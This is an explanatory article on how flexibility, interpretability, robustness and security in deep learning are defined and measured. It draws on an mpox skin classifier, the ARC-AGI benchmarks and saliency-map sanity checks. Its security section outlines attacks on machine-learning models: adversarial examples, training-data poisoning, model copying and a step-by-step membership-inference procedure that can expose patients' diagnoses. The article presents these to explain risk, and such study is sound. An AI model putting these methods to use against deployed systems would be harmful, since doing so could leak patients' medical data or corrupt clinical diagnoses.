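# Flexibility, interpretability, robustness and security in deep learning: what they mean, how they are measured and how they relate

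## What the four properties are and how they differ

In deep learning, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. People want such a program to be right on the examples its developers tried, but they may also want it to take on new tasks, make sense to the people who rely on it, keep working when conditions change, and withstand attack.

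Flexibility is how well a system performs tasks it did not learn in training, and how little experience it needs to do so. Interpretability is the extent to which a person, or a tool acting for them, can correctly explain or predict what a model computes. Robustness is how well an unchanged model maintains its performance on a fixed task when its inputs change. Security is how well a whole system protects its owners and users against attackers with particular goals, knowledge and resources.

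Official documents group these properties in different ways. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a framework for managing AI risk, which is now under revision. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) gives security its own heading, pairs interpretability with explainability, and puts robustness under "valid and reliable". It has no heading for flexibility. According to the chapter, improving one characteristic often weakens another.

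### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) writes it as $f_\theta$. It takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph of someone's skin, and returns a label $y$, such as the name of a disease. The adjustable numbers $\theta$ are the weights, which stay the same once training has ended. The function consists of layers, simpler functions that each work on the output of the layers before. The layers' outputs for a given photograph are the network's internal activations, which differ from one photograph to the next. The last layer produces one score per disease, a further step turns the scores into probabilities, and the network's answer is the disease with the highest probability.

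Training sets the weights. A loss function $L$ measures how far the network's answer lies from the correct label, and the training algorithm looks for weights that make the average loss over $N$ labelled examples small:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}; \theta)$$

The developer wants a low loss across all the photographs the classifier might meet, but nobody has all of them. The generalization gap is the difference between the loss across all those photographs and the loss on the training examples. Developers estimate the gap by holding some examples back. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness, describes the usual random split into training data for setting the weights, validation data for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and test data that play no part in training and give an estimate of the error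 to expect.

That estimate is good only while the photographs in use resemble the ones in the collection. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. A new camera, different lighting or a different mix of patients can cause one. Freiesleben and Grote mention a system that had matched certified ophthalmologists at grading photographs of the retina. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor lighting.

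Labelled medical photographs are scarce, so developers seldom start from random weights. They first train the network on a large general collection (pretraining), then train it further on the specialised data (fine-tuning). A well-known example is the skin-cancer classifier in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017). *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers*, a 2019 review, reports that the classifier was pretrained on 1.28 million images in 1,000 generic categories. It was then fine-tuned on 129,450 photographs of skin, which covered 2,032 different lesions according to *Skin Cancer Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2018 review.

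Large language models, and related models that also accept images, can learn without changing their weights. A user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, the material given to the model along with the question, and the model continues the pattern. The examples affect only the activations, so their effect does not carry over to the next user, who starts with an empty prompt.

### Four questions

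What changes? Who chooses the change? May the model adapt to it? Who judges the result? The answers tell the four properties apart.

| Property | What changes | Who chooses the change | May the model adapt? | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | The task | Whoever brings the new task | Yes, by fine-tuning or from examples in the prompt | An examiner with correct answers to the new task |
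| Interpretability | Nothing | Nobody | No | An examiner who checks the observer's explanation against the model |
| Robustness | The inputs | Circumstances, or a tester within a stated limit | No | An examiner with correct answers to the old task |
| Security | Any part of the system an attacker can reach | The attacker | Yes, and so may the attacker | The owners and users, who see whether the attacker got what they wanted |

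Flexibility and robustness both involve something new, and the third question distinguishes them. Freiesleben and Grote draw a related distinction between testing the robustness of a fixed model and improving it. If a classifier fails on images from a new X-ray machine and its developers retrain it, the result is a different model that needs its own test. Successful retraining would be evidence that the network adapts easily, but the original model would still have failed on those images.

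Robustness and security differ mainly in whether someone is trying to make the model fail. A new camera may change the photographs in ways that happen to cause errors, whereas an opponent deliberately searches for a photograph that the classifier gets wrong. An opponent can also leave the photographs alone and attack the training data or the computer on which the model runs.

Interpretability differs from the other three properties because its tests measure how well an observer understands the model. An explanation method may feed the network altered copies of a photograph to see how the output responds, but the model and its task stay the same. An interpretability score therefore depends on the observer and the explanation method as well as the model. A specialist with good tools may be able to predict the behavior of a network that baffles the doctor who uses it.

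### One classifier, four tests

In 2022 mpox, a viral disease that causes a rash, spread to countries where it had not been endemic. A tool that recognised it from a photograph would have been useful, but few photographs existed. For *A deep-learning algorithm to classify skin lesions from mpox virus infection*, Thieme, Zheng and colleagues (2023) gathered 676 usable photographs from journals, encyclopedias, news articles, social media and 12 patients at Stanford. They took a network with 21.5 million weights, pretrained on the general image collection ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on 518 of the mpox photographs and 12,045 photographs of other skin conditions. On held-out images, the network recognised 91% of the mpox cases and correctly classified 89.8% of the others as not mpox.

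This result measures flexibility as defined above, because the network was allowed to adapt to a new task and was then scored on it. The number of photographs used to adapt it, 518, matters as much as the 91% score. A network that needed 50,000 mpox photographs to do equally well would be less flexible, and that many weren't available in the summer of 2022.

The same study also contains a robustness measurement. All the non-mpox photographs for fine-tuning came from a single repository, DermNet NZ. When Thieme and colleagues repeatedly set aside a fifth of their training collection and tested on that, the network mistook 3.5% of the photographs of other conditions for mpox. On 126,477 photographs from seven other sources, the rate was 10.2%, ranging from 3.4% to 22.0% depending on the source. The network's weights were fixed by then, but the photographs came from different places and showed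 a different mix of diseases. Some of these diseases are ones that human experts can hardly distinguish from mpox either, such as the viral infection orf, and the network flagged 42.9% of the orf images as mpox.

If the network classifies a lesion as mpox, the doctor may want to know why. To explain the network's predictions, Thieme and colleagues used SHAP, which applies a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the pixels as the players and the prediction as the winnings. It produces a map over the photograph, red where the pixels pushed the prediction towards mpox and blue where they pushed it away. In the mpox images that the network classified correctly, the important regions overlapped with the lesions, and red also appeared on the inflamed skin around them.

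Networks sometimes rely on a shortcut, a pattern that happens to go with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Freiesleben and Grote cite a pneumonia classifier that exploited incidental features such as hooks at the edges of X-ray images. If the map's red patches are on the lesion, the network is less likely to be using a shortcut. But an explanation can match what a doctor hopes to see without being faithful, that is, without describing what the network computes. The map also doesn't show which aspect of the lesion mattered, such as its colour or outline, and a doctor who doesn't know that could hardly foresee the trouble with orf. A real test of interpretability would be whether the doctor can use the map to predict what the network will do with another photograph.

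*NeuroPlast*, published in August 2026, includes a test of the move to another hospital, in which a skin-cancer model trained on images from Vienna was applied to images from Barcelona without retraining. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas that the model caught fell from an already poor 45.2% to 18.6%. An October 2026 study, *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, applied a four-class skin-lesion classifier to smartphone photographs it had not been trained on. Its F1 score, which combines the share of a disease's cases that the model finds with how often its diagnoses of that disease are correct, fell from 74.27% to 54.92%. Its AUROC, which measures only how reliably the model gives a higher score to an image that shows a disease than to one that does not, fell only from 0.926 to 0.880. The model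 still ranked the cases fairly well but made much worse decisions about them, so someone who read only the AUROC would have missed most of the decline.

The cause of that drop is less clear, because the smartphone collection had both a different mix of diagnoses and different cameras, and the study treats the drop as the effect of both together. Such results do establish that a score from inside one collection overstates the model's performance. Most studies in the field train and test on portions of the same dataset, which *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review from July 2026, names as the first important reason why they overestimate performance.

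How large a drop is too large? Freiesleben and Grote build the question into their definition. In their account robustness always relates two things, a target $T$ that should stay stable and a modifier $M$ that changes, and it needs two limits, a domain $D$ of changes that count and a tolerance $\alpha$. The target is robust if

$$d(T,\; T_{do(M)=m}) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in } D,$$

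where $d$ measures the distance between two values of the target and $do(M)=m$ means that someone sets the modifier to $m$. For the Vienna model the target is accuracy, the modifier is the hospital, and the domain is Vienna and Barcelona. With a tolerance of five percentage points the model fails, since its accuracy moved by 16.5. With a tolerance of twenty it passes, although few hospitals would want it.

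"Robust" means little without a stated limit on how much performance may vary. Thieme and colleagues describe their mpox network's performance as robust across skin tones. Its false alarm rate was 7.4% for the lightest of six skin types and nearly double that, 13.9%, for the darkest. Whether that difference is small enough to count as robust depends on a limit that nobody had set beforehand.

The last test adds an attacker with a motive. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) argue that medicine may be unusually exposed because so much money depends on a diagnosis. For example, a clinic that bills for removing moles would profit if a model classified harmless moles as malignant. Finlayson and colleagues attacked classifiers in three clinical fields with adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly to make the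 model get them wrong. The attacks were highly successful whether or not the attacker could see inside the model.

A false result is one of several things an attacker might want. In *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems*, He, Meng and colleagues (2019) start from what the owner could lose. Training data can leak, or an attacker can poison them by adding bad examples. A rival can copy the trained model by sending it enough queries. The photographs users submit and the answers they receive are also sensitive. Thieme and colleagues put a version of their network into a web app that invited users to donate photographs, and they suggest training later models on such donations. This could improve the classifier considerably, but it would also, in principle, let an attacker poison the training data. Testing the finished network on a new camera would not reveal this risk.

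Membership inference means working out from a model whether a given record was in its training data. If a clinic fine-tunes a classifier on photographs of its own mpox patients, anyone who can establish that a certain person's photograph was among them learns that the person had mpox. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which dates from 2017. The attacker trains several imitation models on their own data, so they know which records each one was trained on. They note how confident the imitations are about those records and about others, and train a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. They then apply this classifier to the real model's answers. The attack exploits the generalization gap, because when a model does much better on its training examples than on new ones, the two are easier to distinguish.

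An average success rate is a poor summary of the danger from membership inference, because an attack can do little better than guessing on most patients and still expose a handful with unusual records, whom it identifies with near certainty. The usual measure, given in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025), is the share of true members that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members.

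### Where usage is contested

The sharpest disagreement is over whether robustness includes resistance to deliberate attack. Much of the technical literature includes it. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, a 2026 study of software for robustness testing, defines robustness as reliable prediction under specified input changes and divides it into adversarial and non-adversarial robustness. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), the German standard DIN SPEC 92001-2 similarly distinguishes adversarial robustness from robustness to corrupted data. Freiesleben and Grote also include resistance to attack, treating an attacker as one more cause of distribution shift.

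European law, by contrast, places adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in a paragraph that uses the word "robustness", and covers adversarial examples, poisoning and breaches of confidentiality in the next paragraph, under cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret robustness as protection against unintended causes and cybersecurity as protection against intended ones. The choice of word will have legal weight once the article takes effect for high-risk systems, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page dates to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. NIST also lists adversarial examples among security concerns.

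There are good arguments for and against classing adversarial examples under robustness. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, does so because they generally reveal weaknesses in the model that matter even when nobody is attacking it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use them to study how networks divide up their inputs, without assuming an attacker. But they also point out that most networks withstand a lot of random noise yet fail under a tiny alteration designed to fool them. Good behaviour under accidental change is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour under deliberate change, and using "robustness" for both makes it easy to mistake one for the other.

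When a tester alters a fixed model's inputs within a stated limit and counts the correct answers, the count measures robustness, even if the tester picks the worst alterations they can find. "Adversarial robustness" is a fair name for this property. The count is evidence about security only when combined with an argument that real attackers face the same limit and have no easier method of attack.

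The line between robustness and flexibility is also unclear. NIST treats "robustness or generalizability" as one property and extends it to unanticipated uses, so performance on some new tasks would count as robustness. An existing standard for neural networks goes further and asks for steady performance under any circumstances, which *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises as too abstract to test. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026), an attempt at a general mathematical theory, argues that familiar measures, such as accuracy under attack or the distance to the nearest error, each capture only one aspect of a richer structure.

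"Transfer" also has more than one meaning, though this causes less confusion. In transfer learning, a developer reuses a model trained on one task as the starting point for another, as Thieme and colleagues did with their ImageNet network. This is a means to flexibility. An attack transfers when an adversarial example built on one model also causes errors in a different one. This weakens security, because an attacker who cannot see inside a hospital's classifier can practise on a substitute. Dermatology papers also use the word more loosely. *NeuroPlast* uses "transfer" to describe applying a fixed model to data from another institution, which is a matter of robustness.

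Finally, "security" can mean the protection of AI systems, which is the only sense the definition above covers, or what AI systems can do to the security of everything else, by finding flaws in software or breaking into networks. A single experiment can involve both. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* has AI agents audit clinical models for leaks such as membership inference. The result of such an audit depends on both the clinical model's security and the agent's ability to find leaks, so a weak agent can make a leaky model look safe.

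## Measuring flexibility: the ARC-AGI puzzles

The 91% that Thieme and colleagues report for their mpox network is hard to interpret without knowing that the network needed 518 photographs to reach that figure. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made this point more generally in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can use enough training data or hand-written rules to bring a program to almost any level at chess or Go, even if it can't learn anything else.

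Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had. The core of his formula is a ratio,

$$\frac{GD}{P+E},$$

where $P$ is the system's prior knowledge about the task, $E$ is its experience with the task, and $GD$, the generalization difficulty, is how far the test goes beyond that experience. A chess program that reaches a certain strength after 1,000 games therefore beats one with the same prior knowledge that needs 100 million. A program that has already practised every position in the test gets no credit, because it has nothing left to generalize. The full formula weights this ratio and averages it over many tasks. Chollet calls the result intelligence, and it is close to flexibility as defined above.

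Nobody can compute the formula exactly, because it measures knowledge, experience and difficulty by the lengths of the shortest programs that could do certain jobs, and no general method finds the shortest program. Chollet therefore also built a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. It uses AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

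### Puzzles on a grid

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a pattern before and after some change. The solver works out the rule behind the change and applies it to a new grid. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the design limits both terms in the denominator of Chollet's ratio. The puzzles need only "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist or that one shape can be inside another. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, so memorising puzzles or learning statistical patterns from a large collection of them should not help much.

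The puzzles remained difficult for AI systems for several years. In a 2020 competition the winner solved about 20% by brute force, searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best score reached 53.5% through test-time training, which means fine-tuning the model on the examples in a new puzzle before it answers. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that need more steps of reasoning and take people about 300 seconds instead of 30. The winning competition entry that year solved 24% of them. Commercial models have since come close to the maximum score on this test too, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from November 2026, at 95.8%.

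ARC Prize suspects that part of that progress came from training on large numbers of similar puzzles, as Chollet had warned. A developer can have a model generate and solve such puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle is likely to resemble something in the training data. As evidence, the technical paper quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model correctly translated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that the model had already learned the format, but it does not show how much of its score came from training on similar puzzles.

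### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), "There are no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals." The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. They must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply what they learn to later levels, which combine the earlier ideas in harder ways. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't matter.

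The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they looked for a single program that solved both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If they found one, the games were probably too similar. They also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models over the internet, and 55 are for the annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways.

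ARC Prize's claim that humans score 100% means that people can finish every game, though a typical person would not finish all of them. The foundation had about ten members of the public try each game and kept a game if at least two of them finished it. In the data released with ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, only 145 of 342 attempts at the public games (42%) reached the end. On one game, two of 14 players finished.

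### Scoring by actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, counting those spent on finding out how the game works. Let $h$ be the number of actions in the human baseline for a level and $a$ the number the AI took. At launch, a completed level scored

$$S = \min\left(1, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

and an unfinished one scored zero. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it gets $(10/20)^2$, or 25%. If it takes 100, it gets $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. In practice the official test would end before the hundredth action, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping a model at five times the human median. The lowest score for a finished level is therefore about 4%.

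A game's score is a weighted average over its levels, in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a game with five levels, a model that matches the baseline on the first three and completes no more receives $(1+2+3)/15$, or 40%. If it uses twice as many actions as the baseline on those three, it receives 10%.

The human baseline has changed once. At launch it was the second-best player on each level. On 14 April 2026 ARC Prize replaced this with the median player among those who had completed the level, because in one game an early choice, made without enough information, could put the lowest action count out of reach. A single lucky player could therefore set a standard that skill alone couldn't meet. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a good level could make up for a slightly worse one, but a whole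 game still cannot score above 100%. It estimated that the two changes added about half a percentage point to scores. A model that completes many levels could gain more, but every model tested since has been scored against the median, so the change cannot explain the rise from May onwards.

Squaring is more controversial. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a study of the games, points out that it penalises unguided exploration quadratically, which is awkward in a test where players have to explore because nobody explains the rules. ARC Prize argues that a linear score would be too generous, because it would give half credit for taking twice as many actions as a person. The human players who set the baseline were also seeing the games for the first time and had to explore, so a model loses points only for exploring more than they did.

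That answers the charge of unfairness fairly well, but squaring also makes the scores harder to read. A model that finishes every level with twice the human number of actions gets 25%. One that plays as efficiently as a person but never gets past level 2 of 5 gets 20%. These models have quite different weaknesses, but readers can't tell them apart from the total alone. Squaring also exaggerates late progress. A model that goes from twice the human number of actions to the human number gains 75 points, where a linear score would rise by 50.

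### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Scores changed little at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. *Tycho* (2026), which describes a program for playing the games, reports that the best model released by the end of June had reached 1.52%. Scores then rose quickly.

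From September, ARC Prize reported results under two kinds of harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what information the model keeps between moves. The standard harness is the same for every model. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer supplies. All scores below are for the semi-private games.

| Model | Release | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
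|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before launch | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness affects the models' ranking as well as their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 scores about 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra under the standard harness and about two points lower under the adapter.

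The two columns are easy to mix up. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, uses scores from different harnesses. Under the standard harness the jump was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. The list on ARC Prize's *Results* page can lead readers to the same mistake, because its figures for the July models match their standard scores, while those for GPT-6 and later models in the table match their adapter scores.

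### Does the score belong to the model?

GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both tests. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model starts its next turn with only the notes it wrote and a record of recent play. The adapter keeps the reasoning, and when the record grows too long, it condenses the older part instead of dropping it.

OpenAI had already complained about the effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed old material, and it produced only a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that score with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But OpenAI's figure is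 for the public games, which are easier, so it doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol played better.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks down the model's scores by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons before it acts. Under the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. Under the adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, with the lowest score at an effort setting of none. Keeping earlier reasoning helped much more than reasoning more on each turn. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

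One reading is that the standard harness hid an ability the model already had. The adapter gives the model no information about the games, so anything GPT-6 Astra learned about them under the adapter came from playing. The human players also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. For comparing a model's learning with theirs, the adapter is arguably the fairer test, because the standard harness also measures how well a model writes notes for itself.

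ARC Prize now publishes both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness compares models through an identical, minimal interface, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter measures what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. In his reply to OpenAI, which appears in The Decoder's article, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He rules out software written for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

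ARC Prize does not count results on public games as progress, since people who design a harness may have studied them. ARC Prize itself released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, which requires no flexibility. Less extreme cases are harder to judge. A team at Duke University built a harness that lets a model search its own history with code, using three public games to develop it. On a variant of one game outside those three, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, the same model scored 0% with and without it. *Tycho* reports a perfect score on the public games in July with Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the semi-private games with the standard harness.

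The adapter also improved the scores of models from three companies on the semi-private games, which the harness designers had never seen. Better memory alone is not sufficient, however, since similar settings took GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3% on easier games, while GPT-6 Astra came close to 100% on harder ones. The weights and the memory both made a large difference, so a flexibility score describes a model together with its harness. Quoting 62.7% or 99.9% as the flexibility of "GPT-6 Astra" leaves out the harness, which was part of what ARC Prize tested.

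The boundary between a model and its harness can also change. The technical paper predicts that good general ideas from outside harnesses will end up inside commercial models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique before OpenAI built it into o1. In another experiment, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code while it played. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, although the model made many of the tools itself.

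### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize's annual competition deliberately tests complete systems. Entrants must run their programs offline on limited hardware, which rules out the large commercial models. The 2026 results came out on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, against 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and that three other teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize for that track remains unclaimed.

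*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two tracks' public leaderboards. It uses an open model that Frieder compressed to fit the permitted hardware. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the system tests a guess about the rules with a few actions, then records in files the rules it has confirmed or ruled out and the scripts it can reuse. The files remain available when the model's working memory fills up, so they partly serve the adapter's purpose, although the weights do not change in response to the test games.

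Such a system learns during play, but its designer also prepared it for this kind of test, partly by training on recordings of the agent at work. By Chollet's standard, that preparation counts as experience and belongs in the denominator. The technical paper calls it domain-specific overfitting and aims to exclude it from the official leaderboard for commercial models. Preparation is not the whole explanation, though. ARC Prize's account of an earlier Tufa Labs entry says the team credited its gains to image input and better underlying models, and found that hand-made tools hurt performance.

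### Limits of a perfect score

With the adapter and at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Once a model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected a gap in efficiency between people and AI to remain even after models could solve the games.

This score measures efficiency only in actions. It excludes money, though the best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also excludes what the model learned in training, because the count begins with the first move. Chollet's ratio counts that knowledge against a system. ARC-AGI-3 is instead designed to make it irrelevant by keeping most games secret and unlike anything public, so the score is reliable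 only to the extent that this works. If a developer trained a model on millions of invented games that happened to resemble the hidden ones, the model would need few actions and would look more flexible than it is.

ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and it said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a system is AGI. It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization, but points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules that always work the same way, unlike most real-world problems. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

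## Measuring interpretability: explanations tested on scrambled networks

Interpretability has no definite endpoint to measure against, and researchers have often used the word without defining it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates two main meanings. The first is transparency, which means that people can understand how a model works. The second is post-hoc explanation, which tells people something useful about a prediction after it is made but need not show how the model reached it.

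A model can be transparent in several ways. A person may be able to work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, understand each part separately, or understand its training algorithm well enough to prove that it always arrives at the same solution. No type of model is automatically transparent in these ways. A short decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow, but Lipton argues that a very deep one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a model that only adds up weighted inputs can confuse people. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age.

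Post-hoc explanations work with any network and don't reduce its accuracy. People explain their own decisions in much the same way, without knowing what their brains did. Lipton worries that developers who want to satisfy users may end up with plausible but misleading explanations.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, and describe three levels of test. The most direct test gives explanations to experts doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether they do it better. A less demanding test gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output. The least demanding test involves no people and measures a proxy, such as how few inputs a model uses, ideally one that experiments with people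 have already validated. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of research on language, reports that tests on real tasks are rare because they take a long time and apply to only one use.

This definition does not require an explanation to be true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). Its example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

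Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who knew how the model reasoned would not need one. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) did find that language models whose written explanations scored higher for plausibility also tended to score higher for faithfulness. But the sample was small, and users can't infer from a pattern across models whether a particular explanation is faithful.

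### Heat maps on a scrambled classifier

A heat map, or saliency map, marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient,

$$E(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

which gives, for each pixel in the image $x$, how much the score $S$ for a label would change if that pixel changed slightly. These maps can look noisy, and several other methods adjust the gradient to get a clearer picture.

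A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on Inception v3, an image classifier whose five best guesses include the correct label for 93.9% of ImageNet test images. They replaced the weights in 17 steps, from the output back towards the input, and drew new maps for the same images after each step. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

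| Method | How it makes the map | What happened with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures the effect of a slight change in each pixel | The map changed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of regions | The map changed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | The signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
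| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two | The signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided Backprop | Calculates the gradient backwards through the layers and drops negative values on the way | The map hardly changed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backprop | The map hardly changed |

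Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM gave almost the same map for a working classifier as for one whose weights had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such maps cannot help a developer find out what is wrong with a model.

Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients are harder to judge. For example, if an image has three pixels with values of 0, 2 and 5, and the gradients are 3, 1 and −1, the map is 0, 2 and −5. If random weights change the gradients to −2, −1 and 2, the map becomes 0, −2 and 10. The brightest pixel used to count against the label and now counts in favour of it, but it still has the largest magnitude, and the black pixel is still at zero. Someone who looks only at magnitudes will see much the same picture. In the real experiment, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, although the rank correlation between the old and new maps, with signs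 included, had fallen to zero almost at once.

Adebayo and colleagues also used the same training algorithm on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of these labels. The networks could only guess on new images, but Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, which finds sharp boundaries in an image without any training, produces strikingly similar pictures. People may mistake the edge detector's output for an explanation because they expect a classifier to look at an object's edges.

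Failing this test is much more informative than passing it. A useless method that used a network's weights to generate random dots would pass, since new weights would give new dots. The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained both a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backprop highlighted the object each network was trained to name, and these maps looked different from those it produced for a random network. So its maps carry some information about the model, at least when the image contains something irrelevant that a map could wrongly highlight. On an ordinary photograph of one bird, a user would still have trouble noticing from the map that the network was random.

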